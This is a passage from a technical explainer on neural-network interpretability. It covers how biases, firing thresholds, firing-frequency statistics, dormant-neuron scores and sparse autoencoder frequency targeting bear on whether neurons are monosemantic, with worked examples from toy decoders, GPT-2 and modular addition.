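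Jermyn and colleagues could explain why the number of these neurons is close to the number of inputs, but not why it is slightly higher. The cancellation may explain the excess. For 64 neurons to carry 64 independent directions, their outgoing weights must be linearly independent, meaning no combination of them sums to zero unless every multiplier is zero. Positive biases could then never cancel, but a 65th neuron makes cancellation possible. By the same argument, there should be 33 neurons for 32 inputs, as observed, and 129 for 128 inputs, one fewer than the researchers counted.

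These neurons are polysemantic because of their function, not because training stopped too early. About 65 neurons supply the correction for all 512 outputs, so each has to serve many features.

This explanation applies only to decoders in which most features have clean neurons. The decoders trained at low learning rates with biases that started near zero had many more polysemantic neurons, most of which responded to most features. Jermyn and colleagues tried several analyses on them and could not work out what they compute. A positive bias alone therefore doesn't show that a neuron belongs to a linear correction.

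### Comparing biases between neurons

The size of a bias is harder to interpret than its sign. Let v be a neuron's outgoing weights, so that the neuron contributes v·max(0, w·x + b) to the next layer. If we multiply the weights and the bias by a positive number c and divide the outgoing weights by c, the contribution is

(v/c)·max(0, c(w·x) + cb) = (v/c)·c·max(0, w·x + b) = v·max(0, w·x + b)

The network's output is the same for every input, but the bias can now have any size. A bias of −0.4 becomes −4 with c = 10 and −0.04 with c = 0.1. Elhage and colleagues noted that the hidden neurons in their own networks, which have no biases, can also be rescaled without changing the output. Before plotting each neuron, they rescaled it so that its largest incoming weight had size 1.

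The neurons with small biases also have small incoming weights, so their biases may not be small in proportion, and some of these neurons could have the same threshold as a clean neuron. Small incoming weights do not prove that a neuron is unimportant, because large outgoing weights could make up for them. The product of the lengths of the incoming and outgoing weight vectors, ‖w‖·‖v‖, does not depend on c, so it gives a fairer comparison of how much neurons can contribute.

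To compare thresholds, we can express them as feature strengths. Let p_j be the input direction of feature j, which in the decoder is the j-th column of P. When feature j is present alone at strength s, the input is s·p_j and the pre-activation is

s(w·p_j) + b

If w·p_j is positive, the neuron fires when s is greater than

t_j = −b/(w·p_j)

Rescaling multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by c, so t_j stays the same. Suppose one neuron has a bias of −0.2 and w·p_j = 0.4, and another has a bias of −1 and w·p_j = 4. The second bias is five times as large in magnitude, but the second neuron starts firing at a feature strength of 0.25, while the first starts only at 0.5.

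The formula also gives the neuron's behaviour for other combinations of signs. The table assumes that strengths run from 0 to 1.

| w·p_j | Bias | Response to feature j alone |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Fires above t_j, so never if t_j is 1 or more |
| Zero or negative | Negative | Never fires |
| Zero or positive | Positive | Fires at every strength |
| Negative | Positive | Fires at low strengths and stops at t_j |

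A neuron has a separate threshold t_j for each feature. For a neuron with a negative bias, r is 1 when exactly one feature has a positive threshold below 1. The second-lowest positive threshold then shows how close a second feature is to activating the neuron by itself. If it is 1.05, a little interference will be enough for the second feature to activate the neuron. If it is 3, much more interference is needed.

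When we don't know the feature directions, we can still calculate −b/‖w‖, the distance from the origin at which the neuron starts to fire. This doesn't depend on c either, but we can't use it alone to work out how the neuron responds to a particular feature. If the feature columns have length 1, t_j is this distance divided by the cosine similarity between w and p_j. For a distance of 0.3, the threshold is 0.3 for a feature directly along the neuron's weights, 0.6 for one with a similarity of 0.5, and 1.5 for one with a similarity of 0.2. The last feature can never make the neuron fire on its own.

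### How the bias raises the score

The monosemanticity score is calculated from responses that already include the bias, so it does not independently confirm what the bias suggests. For example, the neuron with no bias that responds to four features with 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has r = 0.625. Adding a bias of −0.35 without changing its weights lowers its response to the first feature to 0.65 and the other three to zero, which raises its score to 1.

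The neuron still receives input from all four features. When the second and third features are both present, the pre-activation is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.35 = 0.15, so the neuron fires even though its own feature is absent.

Making the bias more negative never lowers r unless it silences the neuron. It subtracts the same amount from every response that stays positive, so weaker responses lose a larger share. The effect is large in the decoder because there are so many other features. The table gives rough values for increasingly negative biases, using the neuron from the previous section whose weights lie exactly along its own feature's column.

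| Bias | Response to its own feature | Sum of other responses | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 25 | 0.04 |
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 7.7 | 0.10 |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

At a bias of −0.4, most such neurons would respond to no other feature and score exactly 1. The weights are the same in every row, so the increase comes entirely from the bias. Trained weights can also shift away from the columns with the largest overlaps, so a trained neuron may reach a score of 1 with a lower threshold.

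A positive bias has the opposite effect. If a neuron's weighted input is 1 for its own feature and 0 for each of the other 511, a bias of 0.1 makes it respond to its own feature with 1.1 and to every other feature with 0.1, which gives r = 1.1/52.2 ≈ 0.02. A neuron with a positive bias could pass the test only if its weighted input for every other feature were negative enough to cancel the bias, which is practically impossible with 512 random columns in 64 dimensions.

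Part of the sign finding therefore follows from the arithmetic, which guarantees low scores for neurons with positive biases but not high scores for neurons with negative ones. For example, a neuron with weighted inputs of 1 for two features and a bias of −0.35 responds equally to both and has r = 0.5. The rest of the finding is that training produced neurons with thresholds low enough to let one feature pass and high enough to stop the others. We can recalculate r with the bias set to zero to see how much of a neuron's score comes from its weights.

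### Large weights and negative biases in language models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) drew what looks like the opposite conclusion from a similar pattern in language models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, they took large incoming weights together with negative biases as a sign of superposition. They studied seven Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters (weights and biases).

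The researchers looked for neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security" but not to either word when it is paired with a different one. They found many neurons in the early layers that made this distinction almost perfectly. But in more varied text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, so they were polysemantic. The summed activity of three of them separated "social security" from nearly everything else, although none of the three was reliable alone.

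Gurnee and colleagues then multiplied each neuron's bias by the length of its incoming weight vector. They found that the early layers were very different from the rest, with large weights and negative biases, and concluded that roughly the first quarter of the layers use much more superposition.

Their theoretical argument starts with n features, exactly one of which is present at a time, always at strength 1. The network stores them in two dimensions as equally spaced points on a circle of radius α. There are n neurons, one for each feature, and each neuron's weights are the same as its feature's point. When a feature is present, its own neuron has a weighted input of α², and the neurons of the two neighbouring features have α²·cos(2π/n). All the others have less. The first neuron should output 1 and the rest should output 0, which requires

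α² + b = 1 and α²·cos(2π/n) + b = 0

Solving these gives α² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = −cos(2π/n)/(1 − cos(2π/n)). As n grows, neighbouring points become harder to tell apart, so the weight vectors have to be longer and the bias more negative.

Under Gurnee and colleagues' definitions, cos(2π/n)/(cos(2π/n) − 1) is the bias b, although they give it as the product b‖w‖. The weights have length α, so the product is α times as large. The table gives the corrected values and the threshold for the neuron's own feature, which is cos(2π/n).

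| Features (n) | Length of weights | Bias | Bias × length | Firing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 | −0.54 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.29 | −4.24 | −9.69 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 | −11,400 | 0.998 |

The mistake does not affect the argument, because the bias and the product both fall as n grows. With three features, the bias is actually positive, at 0.33. The threshold behaves differently because it can never go above 1.

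Every neuron in this construction is clean, responding to one feature with r = 1, even though the inputs are in superposition. The construction therefore supports the explanation from the decoder, in which clean neurons use negative biases to filter crowded inputs. It doesn't show that neurons with negative biases are polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the construction has as many neurons as features, and that other factors could explain the weights in Pythia. They expect the same filtering when there are fewer neurons than features, and call the evidence suggestive.

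There are good reasons to expect such neurons in a language model, though. An early layer has far more phrases to detect than it has neurons, and a negative bias can make a neuron respond to a pair of words without responding to either word alone. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.6 for each of the words "social", "security", "prime" and "factors", and a bias of −1. One word gives a pre-activation of −0.4, so the neuron stays silent. "Social security" and "prime factors" each give 0.2, so it fires for both. It has a negative bias and is polysemantic. (It would also fire for "social factors", so the network would need other neurons to tell these phrases apart.)

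Which of the two readings applies depends on the layer and the task. A negative bias shows that weak input doesn't activate a neuron, but it doesn't show how many features exceed the neuron's threshold. In a decoder with at least as many neurons as features, each feature can have its own neuron, and a negative bias usually goes with a clean neuron. In a layer with many more features than neurons, several features may have to share a neuron, especially if they never occur together. The number of neurons isn't the only factor, because Jermyn and colleagues also found many clean neurons in decoders with fewer neurons than features when the biases started out negative.

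The product b‖w‖ also has the scaling problem. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights and bias by c multiplies the product by c² without changing what the network computes. Pythia uses GeLU, so the scale isn't completely arbitrary, but −b/‖w‖ would still be a safer way to compare layers.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) comes closest to replicating the sign finding in larger networks. It finds that neurons that recur in separately trained GPT-2 models typically have large weights and large negative biases compared with the other neurons in their layer. Their pre-activations are usually negative and occasionally very positive, as we would expect from neurons that respond only when a specific feature is present.

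This is the same combination of weights and biases that Gurnee and colleagues associate with superposition. Both results can be correct because one compares whole layers and the other compares neurons within a layer. A layer with crowded inputs may have more negative biases overall, while the cleanest neurons in that layer have the most negative ones. But the GPT-2 neurons were not selected with a test like r, which would require a list of features. The evidence that they are monosemantic is the shape of their activity, so it supports the sign finding only indirectly.

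### Output biases

Jermyn and colleagues say their result agrees with an earlier finding by Elhage and colleagues that monosemantic neurons have negative biases. But the biases in the earlier networks are in a different place. The simplest of these networks compresses a list of features x into a few dimensions and reconstructs it as max(0, WᵀWx + b), so each bias belongs to an output. The task assigns each output to one feature from the start, so we cannot use a negative bias there to judge whether a neuron has become clean during training.

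An output bias can help show whether the network has learned a feature. If it hasn't, the best it can do is output the feature's average strength every time. For a feature that is present in 10% of samples with a strength between 0 and 1, that average is 0.05, so the bias is slightly positive. If the network has learned the feature in superposition, a negative bias helps remove interference from other features.

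When features are very rare, samples with no features become common. The outputs for those samples should be zero, so a positive bias increases the loss, while a negative bias adds none because the ReLU removes it. Training on samples with a single feature also pushes biases negative, because the ReLU removes negative interference on the other outputs but not positive interference, which causes an error.

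The size of the bias depends on whether the features vary in strength. With five features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found a pentagon with slightly negative biases and somewhat longer weights to compensate. The construction by Gurnee and colleagues also places five features in a pentagon, but its bias of −0.45 removes all interference between neighbours. That is acceptable when every feature is either absent or at full strength. When strengths vary, as they do in Elhage and colleagues' networks, a threshold of 0.31 would also remove weaker features.

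### Networks without biases

A neuron does not need a negative bias to be clean if there is no interference to remove. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to calculate absolute values using hidden neurons without biases. The features fed into these neurons without first passing through a smaller space. When features were common enough, each neuron represented only one feature. Gromov's network for modular addition has no biases either, and its neurons can still follow a single wave.

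A neuron can have a threshold even if the code gives it no bias. In another set of networks, which had to reproduce their inputs, Elhage and colleagues observed that a hidden layer without biases could imitate biases by averaging over many features. Suppose a neuron has a weight of −0.1 for each of 512 features, and an average sample contains eight features with an average strength of 0.5. Together, those eight contribute about −0.4, typically varying by 0.16 from sample to sample, so they act like a slightly noisy bias.

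A single-feature test would miss this effect because it removes all the other features. If the network has a stored bias, that value would also be misleading. To estimate the effective threshold for feature j in ordinary samples, we can add the average input from all other features to the bias before dividing by w·p_j.

When the same networks had hidden biases, all the biases became positive, which moved the neurons into the range where a ReLU is linear. The task required no nonlinearity in that layer, so the positive biases avoided it. The linear correction in the decoder works the same way, but it involves only about 65 neurons, and the others still use their thresholds.

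### GeLU networks and negative starting values

A GeLU neuron has no exact firing threshold. GeLU is close to zero for very negative pre-activations, dips to about −0.17 near a pre-activation of −0.75, and then rises towards the same line as ReLU. The formula for t_j still gives the strength at which the pre-activation reaches zero, but the neuron's output changes gradually around that point. The size of the bias is also more informative than in a ReLU neuron, because multiplying the pre-activation by c does not multiply the output by c.

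Jermyn and colleagues could also produce highly monosemantic decoders with GeLU by starting from negative biases, but the starting value had to be close to −1, whereas a wide range of sufficiently negative values worked with ReLU. They were not sure why, though they noted that −1 is close to the lowest point of the GeLU curve. One possible reason is that the curve is nearly flat there. Increasing the pre-activation from −1 to −0.8 changes the output by only about 0.01, compared with about 0.12 for an increase from 0 to 0.2. A neuron near the lowest point therefore passes on very little interference, much like a ReLU neuron below its threshold.

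If the biases start negative, the sign of the final bias is weaker evidence, whatever the activation function, because every neuron has a negative bias before training. In the ReLU decoder, each neuron's initial weight vector has a length of about 1 and its bias is about −1. If the feature columns also have length 1, even the best-matching of the 512 features has a threshold of about 2.6 for a typical neuron, so no single feature can activate the neuron and r is zero.

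A neuron that never leaves this state keeps its negative bias. None of its thresholds lies between 0 and 1, which distinguishes it from a clean neuron. We can't determine from the thresholds how often several features together push it above zero, because that depends on how common the features are and which ones occur in the same sample.

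## Reading how often and how strongly a neuron fires

To find out how a neuron behaves on ordinary inputs, we run the network on a large sample of them and record the neuron's output for each one. This works even if nobody knows what the network's features are. But very different neurons can produce similar lists of numbers.

| Statistic | Definition | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency, p | Share of inputs on which the output is above zero | Silent neurons, and neurons that fire too often for a rare feature |
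| Mean, μ | Average output | Neurons that pass on almost nothing |
| Variance, σ² | Average squared distance from the mean | Neurons whose output hardly changes |
| Skewness | Average of ((h − μ)/σ)³ | Occasional large values on one side of the mean |
| Kurtosis | Average of ((h − μ)/σ)⁴ | Rare extreme values on either side |
| Maximum z-score | (h_max − μ)/σ | A strongest response that stands far above the rest |

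A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. We can calculate the last five statistics from the neuron's outputs or from its pre-activations, and the results can be very different.

### The expected frequency of a clean neuron

In the sparse feature decoder, a feature is present with probability ε, and its strength is then uniform between 0 and 1. A clean neuron with firing threshold t responds to the share 1 − t of these strengths. If nothing else affects the neuron, its firing frequency is

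p = ε(1 − t)

With ε = 1/64 and t = 0.4, a clean neuron should fire on 0.94% of inputs, while its feature occurs in 1.56%. The rates differ because the neuron doesn't fire on weak occurrences of the feature.

However, the other features also affect the neuron. If its weights lie along its feature's column, which has length 1, a rough calculation that assumes the feature columns overlap randomly gives the frequencies in the last column of the table.

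| Clean neuron | ε(1 − t) | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1/64, t = 0.4 | 0.94% | about 3.5% |
| ε = 1/64, t = 0.8 (the second neuron of a pair) | 0.31% | about 0.4% |
| ε = 1/256, t = 0.3 | 0.27% | about 1% |

The formula works well for the high-threshold neuron, but its result is too low by a factor of almost four for the other two. In the first row, the feature is present in only about a quarter of the inputs that make the neuron fire, yet the neuron can still have a monosemanticity score of 1.

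Most of these false firings are weak. Inputs that contain the feature account for only a quarter of the firings but slightly more than half of the neuron's total output. The feature is present in nearly two-thirds of the firings with outputs above 0.2. Firing frequency is therefore worth calculating at more than one output level.

A frequency above ε(1 − t) can mean that the neuron receives a lot of interference or responds to several features. Without interference, a neuron that responded to two features with a threshold of 0.4 each would fire on about 1.9% of inputs, less than the 3.5% for a clean neuron with interference. So we can't tell from a moderate excess which explanation is right. A very large excess is more informative, since the neurons that supply the decoder's linear correction fire on nearly every input.

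If a neuron fires less often than expected, other features may be suppressing it, or it may respond only to a combination of features. We may also have assumed the wrong threshold. For example, the second neuron of a pair would seem to fire too rarely if we expected it to have the same threshold as the first.

When we know the features, we can separate these cases by splitting the sample into inputs that contain the neuron's feature and inputs that do not. The neuron in the first row fires on about 60% of the inputs with its feature and just under 3% of those without it. The overall frequency combines these two rates, so we can't see the difference between them from that number alone.

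Clean neurons also have no single expected firing frequency when some features are more common than others. Jermyn and colleagues trained some decoders on features whose frequencies were proportional to i^(−1.1), where i is the feature's rank. The most common of 512 such features occurs about 950 times as often as the rarest, so two equally clean neurons could fire at very different frequencies.

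### What the strength of firing adds

The maximum z-score, skewness and kurtosis depend heavily on how often a neuron fires, so higher values don't necessarily mean that a neuron is cleaner. If a neuron fires on a fraction p of inputs, with the same output each time, its maximum z-score is √((1 − p)/p), and its kurtosis is about 1/p when p is small. These values are about 10 and 100 for a neuron that fires on 1% of inputs, and about 100 and 10,000 for an equally clean neuron that fires on 0.01%.

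The ReLU causes a further problem, which the table illustrates with two hypothetical neurons. The first is the clean decoder neuron with a threshold of 0.4 and no interference. The second has normally distributed pre-activations that represent nothing in particular. Its bias lets it fire only when its weighted input is more than two standard deviations above average.

| Neuron | Firing frequency | Skewness of output | Kurtosis of output |
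|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, without interference | 0.94% | 13 | 190 |
| Noise above a threshold | 2.3% | 12 | 190 |

Skewness and kurtosis barely distinguish the two neurons' activations, because the ReLU sets nearly all of the second neuron's values to zero and leaves a few positive ones. The second neuron's pre-activations would reveal the difference, since they have a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. It is therefore better to compute both statistics on pre-activations.

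The maximum z-score has had some success for selecting units in sparse autoencoders. Chen and colleagues found that units with higher scores were more likely to have a close match in an autoencoder trained from different random starting values. But the score uses only the largest output, so it can vary a lot between samples.

### Scores for silent neurons

A neuron that never fires is easy to describe but not always easy to define in practice, because some neurons fire very rarely or very weakly. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared each neuron's average absolute output with the average for its layer:

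s_i = mean(|h_i|) / [(1/H) Σ_k mean(|h_k|)]

H is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is no higher than a cut-off τ. A score of 1 means that the neuron is as active as the average neuron in its layer. (The paper describes the scores as summing to 1 within a layer, but the formula makes them average 1.)

Sokar and colleagues used τ = 0 for most of their analysis, which counts only completely silent neurons as dormant. For most of their experiments on reviving neurons, they used 0.1, which gave better results than 0 or 0.025. They studied networks trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards, and found that the share of dormant neurons rose steadily as the networks learned to play Atari games. Neurons that became dormant usually stayed dormant, and removing them did not affect performance.

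The number of dormant neurons seems to rise steadily in reinforcement learning because the training targets keep changing. When the researchers trained an image classifier with fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell over time. When they shuffled the labels during training, it rose sharply after each shuffle. The decoder and modular addition both have fixed targets, so we shouldn't expect the same steady increase in them.

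A cut-off above zero can mislead in a layer that contains very different kinds of neurons. Suppose a decoder has 65 correction neurons with an average output of 0.4, 513 clean neurons with an average output of 0.003, and 446 silent neurons. The layer's average is about 0.027, so each clean neuron scores 0.11, just above the cut-off of 0.1. Halving a clean neuron's weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights would make it count as dormant without changing what the network computes.

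Later papers have changed the definition, so percentages of dormant neurons from different papers may not be comparable. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) attributes its measure to Sokar and colleagues but uses a fixed cut-off, such as 10⁻⁵, without dividing by the layer's average. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses separate criteria for different activation functions, because a single relative cut-off does not suit functions with very different output ranges.

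*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the form of the score but replaces the size of a neuron's output with the size of its gradient, to find neurons that can no longer learn, whether or not they are active. In simple ReLU networks, resetting neurons by either score worked about equally well. The original score did worse in networks with other activation functions, normalization layers or several branches that merge. In one such network, it missed many neurons that had stopped learning and led to resets of others that were still learning well.

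The gradient score, as Liu and colleagues write it, uses the gradient with respect to the neuron's output, which can be large even when a ReLU neuron is silent. The gradient with respect to the silent neuron's incoming weights, which determines whether those weights can change, is zero. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this second gradient and resets a neuron only if both its activity and this gradient are low.

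A low gradient doesn't prove that a neuron is silent, either, because the incoming weights of a neuron that fires often also get no gradient if its outgoing weights are zero. For the small networks considered here, reporting the firing frequency and the gradient separately is simplest.

### Training neurons to fire at a chosen rate

So far, we have used firing frequency to describe neurons after training. Chen and colleagues asked whether it also affects what neurons learn. They studied sparse autoencoders with one hidden layer, in which each neuron uses the same weight vector to detect a direction in the input and to reconstruct it.

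In their controlled experiment, they generated n random feature directions in d dimensions. Each input combined s = 3 randomly chosen features with equal strength, so each feature appeared in a fraction of about f = s/n of the inputs. They then trained autoencoders while adjusting the biases to hold the neurons at a chosen firing frequency p, and repeated this for many values of p and d. They measured the feature recovery rate with a cut-off of a third of the smallest angle between any two features, so no neuron could count for two features.

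With 128 features and 512 neurons, the autoencoders recovered most features over a wide range of firing frequencies above f. With 65,536 features and about 262,000 neurons, they did so only in a narrow range, which shrank as the number of dimensions fell. Chen and colleagues call this neuron resonance. Their theory gives the approximate range as

f ≲ p ≲ min(√f, d·f)

The symbol ≲ means that the limits ignore logarithmic factors. For n = 65,536, s = 3 and d = 64, the range runs from the feature frequency f, about 0.005%, to d·f, about 0.3%. However, the simple formula assumes that s is large. For s = 3, the full theorem reduces the upper limit to about 0.06%. These limits are best read as orders of magnitude.

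The lower limit makes sense because a neuron that fires less often than its feature occurs must miss some of the inputs it could learn from. The upper limit comes from the inputs that do not contain the feature. Let α be the cosine similarity between a neuron's weights and the feature it is learning. Without noise and constant factors, the proof shows that one training step gives, at worst,

1/α_new = 1 + (p/(d·f))·(1/α_old)

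In 64 dimensions, a random neuron typically starts with α near 0.125. If p is a tenth of d·f, the formula gives an α of 0.56 after one step and 0.85 after two. If p is ten times d·f, the formula no longer guarantees any progress, because the neuron fires on so many inputs without the feature that their combined effect can outweigh that of the inputs with it.

For the sparse feature decoder, the same expression would give a range from 1.6% to 12.5%. The 3.5% estimated for a clean neuron with interference is inside this range, and the 0.94% estimated without interference is below it. But the theory doesn't cover the decoder, whose features vary in strength and which is given the correct feature list during training. In the autoencoder experiment, every feature had the same strength when present, so there were no weak occurrences that a neuron could fail to fire on.

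### How the biases control the rate

A real dataset has features of many different frequencies, and nobody knows them in advance. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the neurons into groups with different target frequencies, each a fixed fraction of the one before. The default is ten groups with targets from 10% down to 0.01%. Training then works as follows:

1. An ordinary training step updates the weights and output scales, but leaves the biases alone.
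2. The algorithm records how often each neuron fires and its largest pre-activation.
3. After a set number of inputs, it lowers the bias of every neuron that fired more often than its group's target. The reduction is a small fraction, such as 1%, of that neuron's largest pre-activation.
4. It raises the bias of any neuron that hardly fired. The size of this increase depends on the average of the largest pre-activations in the neuron's group.
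5. It keeps all biases between −1 and 0, clears the records and continues training.

The algorithm does not adjust a neuron that fires less often than the target but more often than the minimum, so the target is closer to an upper limit than an exact setting. If a feature is more common than the highest target, the algorithm keeps lowering the bias of any neuron that learns it. Chen and colleagues later recommended a highest target of 50%, which is how often a random neuron with no bias fires.

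One experiment tested whether the target frequencies mattered, using 128 features in 42 dimensions, each present in about 9% of inputs. With targets from 50% down to 0.1%, the autoencoder recovered all the features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. With targets from 1% down to 0.1%, it recovered only 3.9% of them at that threshold. The training algorithm was the same, so this is good evidence that the frequency range affects learning.

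The test also included TopK autoencoders, which keep only the K most active neurons for each input. These recovered 98.4% of the features with K = 20, but only 23.4% with K = 50. Half of the inputs contained three features and the other half contained 20, so no single K matched them all.

### What the proof assumes

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every feature gets at least one neuron whose direction approaches the feature's direction after a small number of training steps. The proof covers a simpler algorithm with a single target frequency and a fixed bias. It assumes that the feature directions are drawn at random from a normal distribution, that each input contains only a few features, that no two features occur together too often, and that all features are similarly common. It also replaces ReLU with a smooth function and makes the neurons' outputs so small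 that the neurons learn independently of one another.

The proof's most demanding condition is that the autoencoder has at least about n/p^s neurons. With n = 65,536 features, s = 3 features per input and a firing frequency p of 0.06%, this is more than 10¹⁴ neurons. The experiment used about 262,000. The proof therefore does not explain why an autoencoder of that size succeeded, although the experiment suggests that the result holds well beyond the proof's conditions.

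The evidence from language models is weaker because their true features are unknown. Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 66,000 neurons from six random starting points on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. On average, 0.37% of an autoencoder's neurons matched a neuron in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 0.32% for TopK. An older method that penalizes the neurons' total activity was more consistent than either by most criteria, though not among the most active 0.05% of neurons.

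Among the 10% of neurons with the highest maximum activations, 3.66% had a match. That is ten times the share for all neurons, so almost every matched neuron was in this group. The improvement over TopK is consistent across runs, but more than 99% of all neurons had no match, and some of those could still represent real features.

### Why the right frequency is not enough

We can make almost any neuron fire at a chosen rate by changing its bias, whatever its weights are, so a matching frequency cannot show that a neuron has learned a feature. Chen and colleagues claim only that holding neurons at suitable frequencies during training helps them learn features.

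In the decoder, for example, a clean neuron with a threshold of 0.4 fires on 0.94% of inputs if we ignore interference. A neuron that responds to two features, with a threshold of 0.7 for each, fires on 0.3/64 of inputs, or 0.47%, for each feature, so its total is also 0.94%. If the two features never occur together, the two neurons' outputs have the same distribution apart from scale, and therefore the same skewness, kurtosis and maximum z-score. A statistic based only on the outputs could distinguish the neurons only by their scale, which is arbitrary.

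If the two features are independent, they occur together in about one input in 4,096. These inputs can produce unusually large outputs, which raise the kurtosis from about 190 to about 480. The polysemantic neuron then has the higher kurtosis, so choosing the neurons with the highest kurtosis would favour the wrong one.

Chen and colleagues describe a related case in which feature a is always present together with either b or −b. An autoencoder can reconstruct these inputs perfectly with one neuron for a + b and another for a − b. The first neuron fires exactly as often as b occurs, but its weights also contain a. It detects b in this dataset, but it would also respond if a ever appeared without b or −b.

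### Units that almost never fire

A unit that fires on one input in 100,000 needs checking before anyone counts it as a rare and specific feature, as an autoencoder trained in 2023 shows. In this replication of the AI company Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders, about 60% of the units fired on fewer than one input in 10,000, compared with about 11% in one of Anthropic's own autoencoders.

The rare units had nearly the same incoming weights. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity with their average direction was above 0.95. On one input, 95% of them fired together. Their outgoing weights, however, pointed in many different directions. Removing all the rare units lowered the autoencoder's reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

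The units' firing frequencies alone would have suggested many separate rare features. But their incoming weight vectors suggested that most of the units responded to the same thing, and that some fired more often than others because their biases and vector lengths differed. It remained unclear what they were responding to.

Random starting values cannot fully explain the shared direction, because a second autoencoder with a different random start had almost the same one (cosine similarity 0.96). Yet this agreement between separately trained networks did not lead to an identifiable feature. An autoencoder whose weights were prevented from using that direction developed another group of rare units with a new shared direction.

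This may happen because the penalty on activity pushes useless units to fire as rarely as possible, and they all end up doing so in the same way. No later study seems to have tested this for the same group of units. Chen and colleagues found a related problem when they pushed their autoencoders towards even rarer firing, which left more than half of the neurons dead. Comparing the incoming directions of any large group of rarely firing units is a quick way to check whether they are really separate detectors.

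### Neurons that recur in language models

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* looked for neurons that recur across five separately trained versions of GPT-2. It recorded neuron activity on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) and, for each neuron in one model, found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. It then subtracted the correlation it got after randomly mixing the neurons in a layer, and called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

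Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized GPT-2 model (1.27%) met this standard for universality, compared with 1.26% in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 4.16% in a small GPT-2 model. Universal neurons fired less often than most neurons in their layer, and their pre-activations had very high skewness and kurtosis. The other neurons usually had skewness near 0 and kurtosis near 3, as in a normal distribution.

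Many universal neurons also had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular word, some to a comma in the previous position, and some to medical text. This supports using skewness and kurtosis to find promising neurons in a language model. It doesn't show that every neuron with high values is clean, because the researchers selected neurons by how well they recurred and then examined their statistics.

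By contrast, the neurons that fired most often had incoming and outgoing weights that pointed in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the layers, and few were universal. The researchers could not explain this pattern.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through training and found that removing them significantly increased the models' errors. This is evidence that the networks use these neurons, and firing statistics cannot provide such evidence.

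The same statistics are much less useful in the two small networks. A rough calculation gives a kurtosis of about 5 for the pre-activations of a clean decoder neuron and just under 4 for those of a neuron with random weights. The difference is small because interference accounts for most of the variation in both. In a language model, a clean neuron's feature may be much rarer and stand out far more clearly.

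In modular addition, these statistics are misleading. A perfectly clean neuron fires on about half of all inputs, and its pre-activations have a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 2.25. By the standards of the GPT-2 study, it would look like an ordinary neuron or even less promising. A clean neuron also may not recur in another network, because different networks can solve the task with different frequencies.

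### How many inputs are enough

If a neuron has a firing frequency of p, the probability that it stays silent on N independent inputs is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

This falls to 5% when N is about 3/p. If a feature is present in one input in 10,000, a neuron that fires every time it appears therefore needs about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of firing at least once. With a threshold of 0.4, the neuron misses 40% of the feature's appearances, so it needs more inputs. The table gives approximate numbers for such a neuron, again ignoring interference.

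| Aim | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 95% chance that the neuron fires at least once | 50,000 |
| 99% chance that it fires at least once | 77,000 |
| 95% chance that all of 1,024 such neurons fire at least once | 165,000 |
| A frequency estimate with a typical error of 10% | 1.7 million |

In more than half of tests on 10,000 inputs, this neuron would never fire. A report that a neuron is silent should therefore include the number of inputs tested. If a neuron never fired on N inputs, we can say with 95% confidence only that it fires on fewer than about 3/N of all inputs.

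The same problem affects algorithms that adjust biases during training. Chen and colleagues measured firing frequencies over about 40,000 tokens at a time in their language-model experiments. In 40,000 independent inputs, a neuron with a true frequency of 0.01% would fire four times on average, and would be silent about 2% of the time. At 0.001%, it would be silent in about two-thirds of such samples, and the algorithm could raise its bias unnecessarily. Neighbouring words in a text are not independent, so 40,000 tokens may contain less information than 40,000 separate samples. Chen and colleagues also found that frequencies below 0.01% were hard to keep stable.

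If we know the features, we can avoid most of this sampling. A neuron with a threshold of 0.4 fires on 60% of the inputs that contain its feature, so four such inputs give it a better than 97% chance of firing at least once. Testing 512 features this way takes about 2,000 inputs, however rare the features are. In modular addition with p = 113, we can run all 12,769 possible input pairs and see whether a neuron ever fires on the task.

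## Measuring neurons that should be periodic

We have to look at a neuron's weights to tell whether it is clean in modular addition, because firing statistics can't identify a clean neuron there. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron has three lists of weights: one for the possible values of a, one for the possible values of b, and one for the possible answers c. With p = 97, each list has 97 entries. A neuron is clean if all three lists follow waves of the same frequency.

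### Why a clean neuron has one frequency

Gromov's exact solution gives each neuron a single frequency. To see why, suppose we give a neuron two frequencies instead, k₁ and k₂, with strengths u and v. Leaving out the shifts, its weight for the number a is

u·cos(2πk₁a/p) + v·cos(2πk₂a/p)

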